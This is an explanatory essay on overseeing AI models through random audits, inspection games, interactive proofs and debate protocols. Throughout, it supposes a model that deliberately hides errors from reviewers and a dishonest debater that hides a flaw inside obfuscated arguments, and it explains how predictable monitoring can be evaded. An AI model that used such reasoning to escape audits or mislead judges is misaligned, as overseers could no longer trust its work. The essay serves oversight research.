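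Freivalds' vector and Lipton's shuffle are chosen at random, so whoever makes the error can't predict them, and both give every error some chance of being caught. Unpredictability alone isn't enough. Suppose one reviewer catches 90% of file-access bugs but no arithmetic bugs, and another does the reverse. A model that knows who will read its code can always get a bug through. If the developer picks the reviewer by coin toss after the model has submitted the code, each kind of bug has a 45% chance of being caught. But if neither reviewer knows about symbolic links, the coin toss won't help catch the faulty directory test.

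### Random audits

Random audits apply the same idea when there is too much work to check in full. Suppose a program has 100 modules, and 20 of them have contained 80% of the model's honest mistakes so far. The developer has time to audit 20 modules, and an audit finds every bug in a module.

| Modules audited | Honest mistakes caught | Chance of catching one error in the least-audited modules |
|---|---|---|
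| The 20 error-prone modules | 80% | 0% |
| 16 of those 20 and 4 of the other 80, at random | 65% | 5% |
| 20 of all 100, at random | 20% | 20% |

The plan that catches the most honest mistakes leaves 80 places where a model could safely hide an error. A developer who protects against this will catch fewer honest mistakes. Under the mixed plan, a model that placed an error in each of 20 successive versions of the program would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once. The chances of catching each error are independent because the developer draws a new sample for every version.

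Game theorists study such situations as *inspection games*. Suppose the model gains g from an undetected error and loses L if the developer catches it. The developer audits a share a of the modules, and an audit catches the error with probability d. Placing an error doesn't pay on average if

a × d ≥ g / (g + L)

If the loss is nine times the gain, the right-hand side is 10%. The developer would then have to audit 20% of the modules if audits catch half of the errors. If audits catch only 5% of some kind of error, as with the least visible security faults in the earlier example, even auditing every module would not be enough.

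The developer also has to keep auditing when nothing turns up. Suppose an audit takes two hours, catches half of the errors, and an undetected error sets the developer back 100 hours. An audit is then worth the time only if at least 4% of modules contain a placed error. If the developer decides case by case whether to audit, then in equilibrium the developer audits 20% of modules and the model places errors in 4% of all modules. A developer who commits in advance to auditing slightly more than 20% removes the model's incentive to place errors. The developer can safely announce that figure as long as nobody can predict which modules will be audited.

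This reasoning assumes that the model weighs the risk of being caught, so it doesn't apply to selected errors. Random audits can still help against those errors if the developer uses the audits in training. If a thorough audit sometimes catches an error that the usual rater always misses, the error's average reward falls below that of a correct answer, however rare the audits are. That fits the earlier experiment, in which giving an evaluator model the true answer for 1% of prompts prevented a collapse in accuracy. How often audits are needed in other settings would have to be tested.

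### Proofs that depend on human answers

Freivalds' test works because an equation defines the right answer, but no equation defines whether a contract is fair or an experiment supports its conclusion. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) ask in *How to Avoid Debate* what kind of soundness is possible when correctness depends on human judgement.

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a much weaker verifier. The verifier should accept true statements and, whatever the prover does, reject false ones with high probability. Researchers have found such proofs for a very wide range of computations. Many rely on two different polynomials having the same value at only a few points. If both have degree at most 100, they match at no more than 100 points, so comparing them at a point drawn at random from a million reveals the difference at least 99.99% of the time.

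To use this, the verifier needs a mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody can write one for human judgement. The verifier can only ask a person a question and receive an answer. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof can cover every computation of this kind. If a conclusion rests on 10,000 human answers and a single wrong one would reverse it, the verifier has to check them all, as with the single falsified entry in the matrix.

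Chen and colleagues show that a sound proof is possible if the computation is *robust*, meaning that the conclusion stays the same even if a small fraction ε of the answers change. To support a false conclusion, the prover must then falsify more than that fraction. The number of human answers the verifier must check is roughly proportional to 1/ε. If ε is 1%, a random sample of 300 answers would include a false one about 95% of the time.

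The prover could still cheat by altering its record after learning which answers the verifier wanted to see. To prevent this, one of the protocols requires the prover to send a checksum first, a short summary that commits the prover to a particular record. The record is therefore fixed before the prover knows what the verifier will examine, as the matrix product is in Freivalds' test.

Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this doesn't help with mistakes that most people share.

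### Debate as a search for the flaw

Random sampling is a poor way to find one decisive error, but an opponent who understands the work might find it directly. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, relies on such an opponent. One model defends an answer and another attacks it, and they narrow their disagreement until a person can settle it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. Bob claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step, and Bob objects to one step, a call to a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the system runs a different version. The judge only has to check which version is installed.

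In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculate how few bits a judge might have to read in a debate. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other, Bob, points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. If the computation has about a million simple steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob means and three more to check it. If only one step were wrong, a judge who checked a single step at random would have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding it.

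The efficiency comes from Bob, so the guarantee holds only if he finds the error. The calculation assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Chen and colleagues add that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. Two copies of the same model would be equally able but might share the same blind spots.

### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

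Real debaters can't always find the flaw in an argument, even when they know there is one. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, ran debates between people about physics questions and found that a dishonest debater could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't say which without factoring the number. If the debater splits each range into smaller ones, nearly every claim the judge examines will be true. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could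 learn to distrust arguments of this form. But in the physics debates, dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones.

One debate method doesn't require the debater to know where the error is. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if their answer is wrong. They assert it, argue that it supports their answer, and repeat. If the answer is wrong, about five of every ten such subclaims will be false on average, which is usually enough to "prove" almost anything. An overseer can't catch the debater by asking where the flaw is, because the debater doesn't know either.

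Honest arguments can be just as long, and a single mistake can undermine them too. One honest physics argument had around 30 steps even though the debaters had expanded less than half of them. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual step to side with the honest debater. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, the judge should be only 37% sure that all of them are right.

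Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate may justify trust in an argument only if a random search could find the flaw. The argument must be short enough to search or so robust that only many errors together could make it wrong. They think many important decisions can't be justified by arguments of this kind.

They had more success against a different tactic, in which a debater uses a vague term and later gives it whatever meaning is convenient. They save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is in dispute, so it must commit to one meaning or risk contradicting itself. As with the random vector, the debater can't foresee the test, so it can't tailor a false answer to pass it.

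### Estimating instead of finding

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to deal with obfuscated arguments through *prover-estimator debate*, which gives Bob an easier task. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob only estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches a question a person can answer. Alice earns a reward if she was right about the direction of Bob's error.

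Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten, so each has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that this estimate is too low for a given subclaim, she gains 0.1 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Ignoring how the protocol scales its rewards, her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0, so she can't profit from a flaw that she can't locate.

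Bob could use the same tactic against an honest argument. If Alice correctly supports a claim with 100 true subclaims, all necessary, he could say that one of them is false and give each a 99% chance of being true. He would be rejecting a true claim, but each estimate would be off by only one percentage point, so Alice would gain very little by correcting him. The guarantee for honest arguments therefore requires stability. An argument is *ρ-stable* if changing each subclaim with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all 100 of its subclaims has a ρ of 100.

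Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice earns at least a certain average reward against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim. They also prove that for any dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average reward low, even if her argument is unstable and neither of them can find the flaw. Unstable arguments therefore lose even when they are true, which makes the method less useful but not less safe. A developer could also tell from Alice's average reward whether training had worked.

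According to the proof, Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's, but the bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, this factor alone is about a billion. The guarantee for false claims is also an average over questions, so a model that lied only on a few rare but important questions might barely affect it.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The corrected version is from July 2026.

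### Random search within a debate

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that holds for each question. Alice again breaks the claim into subclaims but now says which of them are true. If her conclusion is too sensitive to a few of these answers, she loses immediately. Otherwise, the debate continues on a subclaim that Bob picks at random, so he doesn't need to know which ones are false.

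Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random would catch an error at least 17/66 of the time, or about 26%. If she had said that 50 papers supported the claim, she might be wrong about only one, and a random check might catch it only 2% of the time.

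For other arguments, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. The weights must add up to at least 1 across any set of answers that would reverse the conclusion if they all changed, and he makes their total, ρ, as small as possible. If he then picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight, he finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. In the example, ρ is about 3.9 when Alice cites 66 papers and exactly 50 when she cites 50. Li and colleagues show that ρ is the same quantity as stability in prover-estimator debate.

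In a debate with d levels, Bob has at least a 1/ρᵈ chance of reaching a false answer at the end, whether the original false claim was an honest mistake or a lie. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, so 191 independent debates would expose a false claim at least 95% of the time. If each step has 99 subclaims, checking every answer at the bottom would take up to 970,299 human judgements.

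Li and colleagues also prove that, within this framework, no method that can only ask people questions can do much better. Any such method needs on the order of ρᵈ human judgements to find the flaw reliably. Within their model, this supports Barnes and Christiano's suspicion that debate can only be trusted where a random search would work. To do better, researchers would need to know more about the structure of human judgement or find a way to exploit the limits on Alice's computing power.

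All of these proofs assume that the human judge's final answer is correct. If the judge doesn't know that a symbolic link can lead out of a directory, Alice can arrange her argument to end with the question of whether the faulty directory test is enough. The judge will say yes unless Bob manages to explain the problem. Smaller questions should leave fewer blind spots, but the catch rate for errors in any that remain again depends on who chose the error.

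The proofs also assume ideal debaters, which training may not produce. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on scalable oversight should centre on learning. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that most of the positive experimental results come from debates in which the judge could not see reference material, a handicap that real judges might not have. It also warns that a lying model can win by being more convincing. Bodkin and colleagues report no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.
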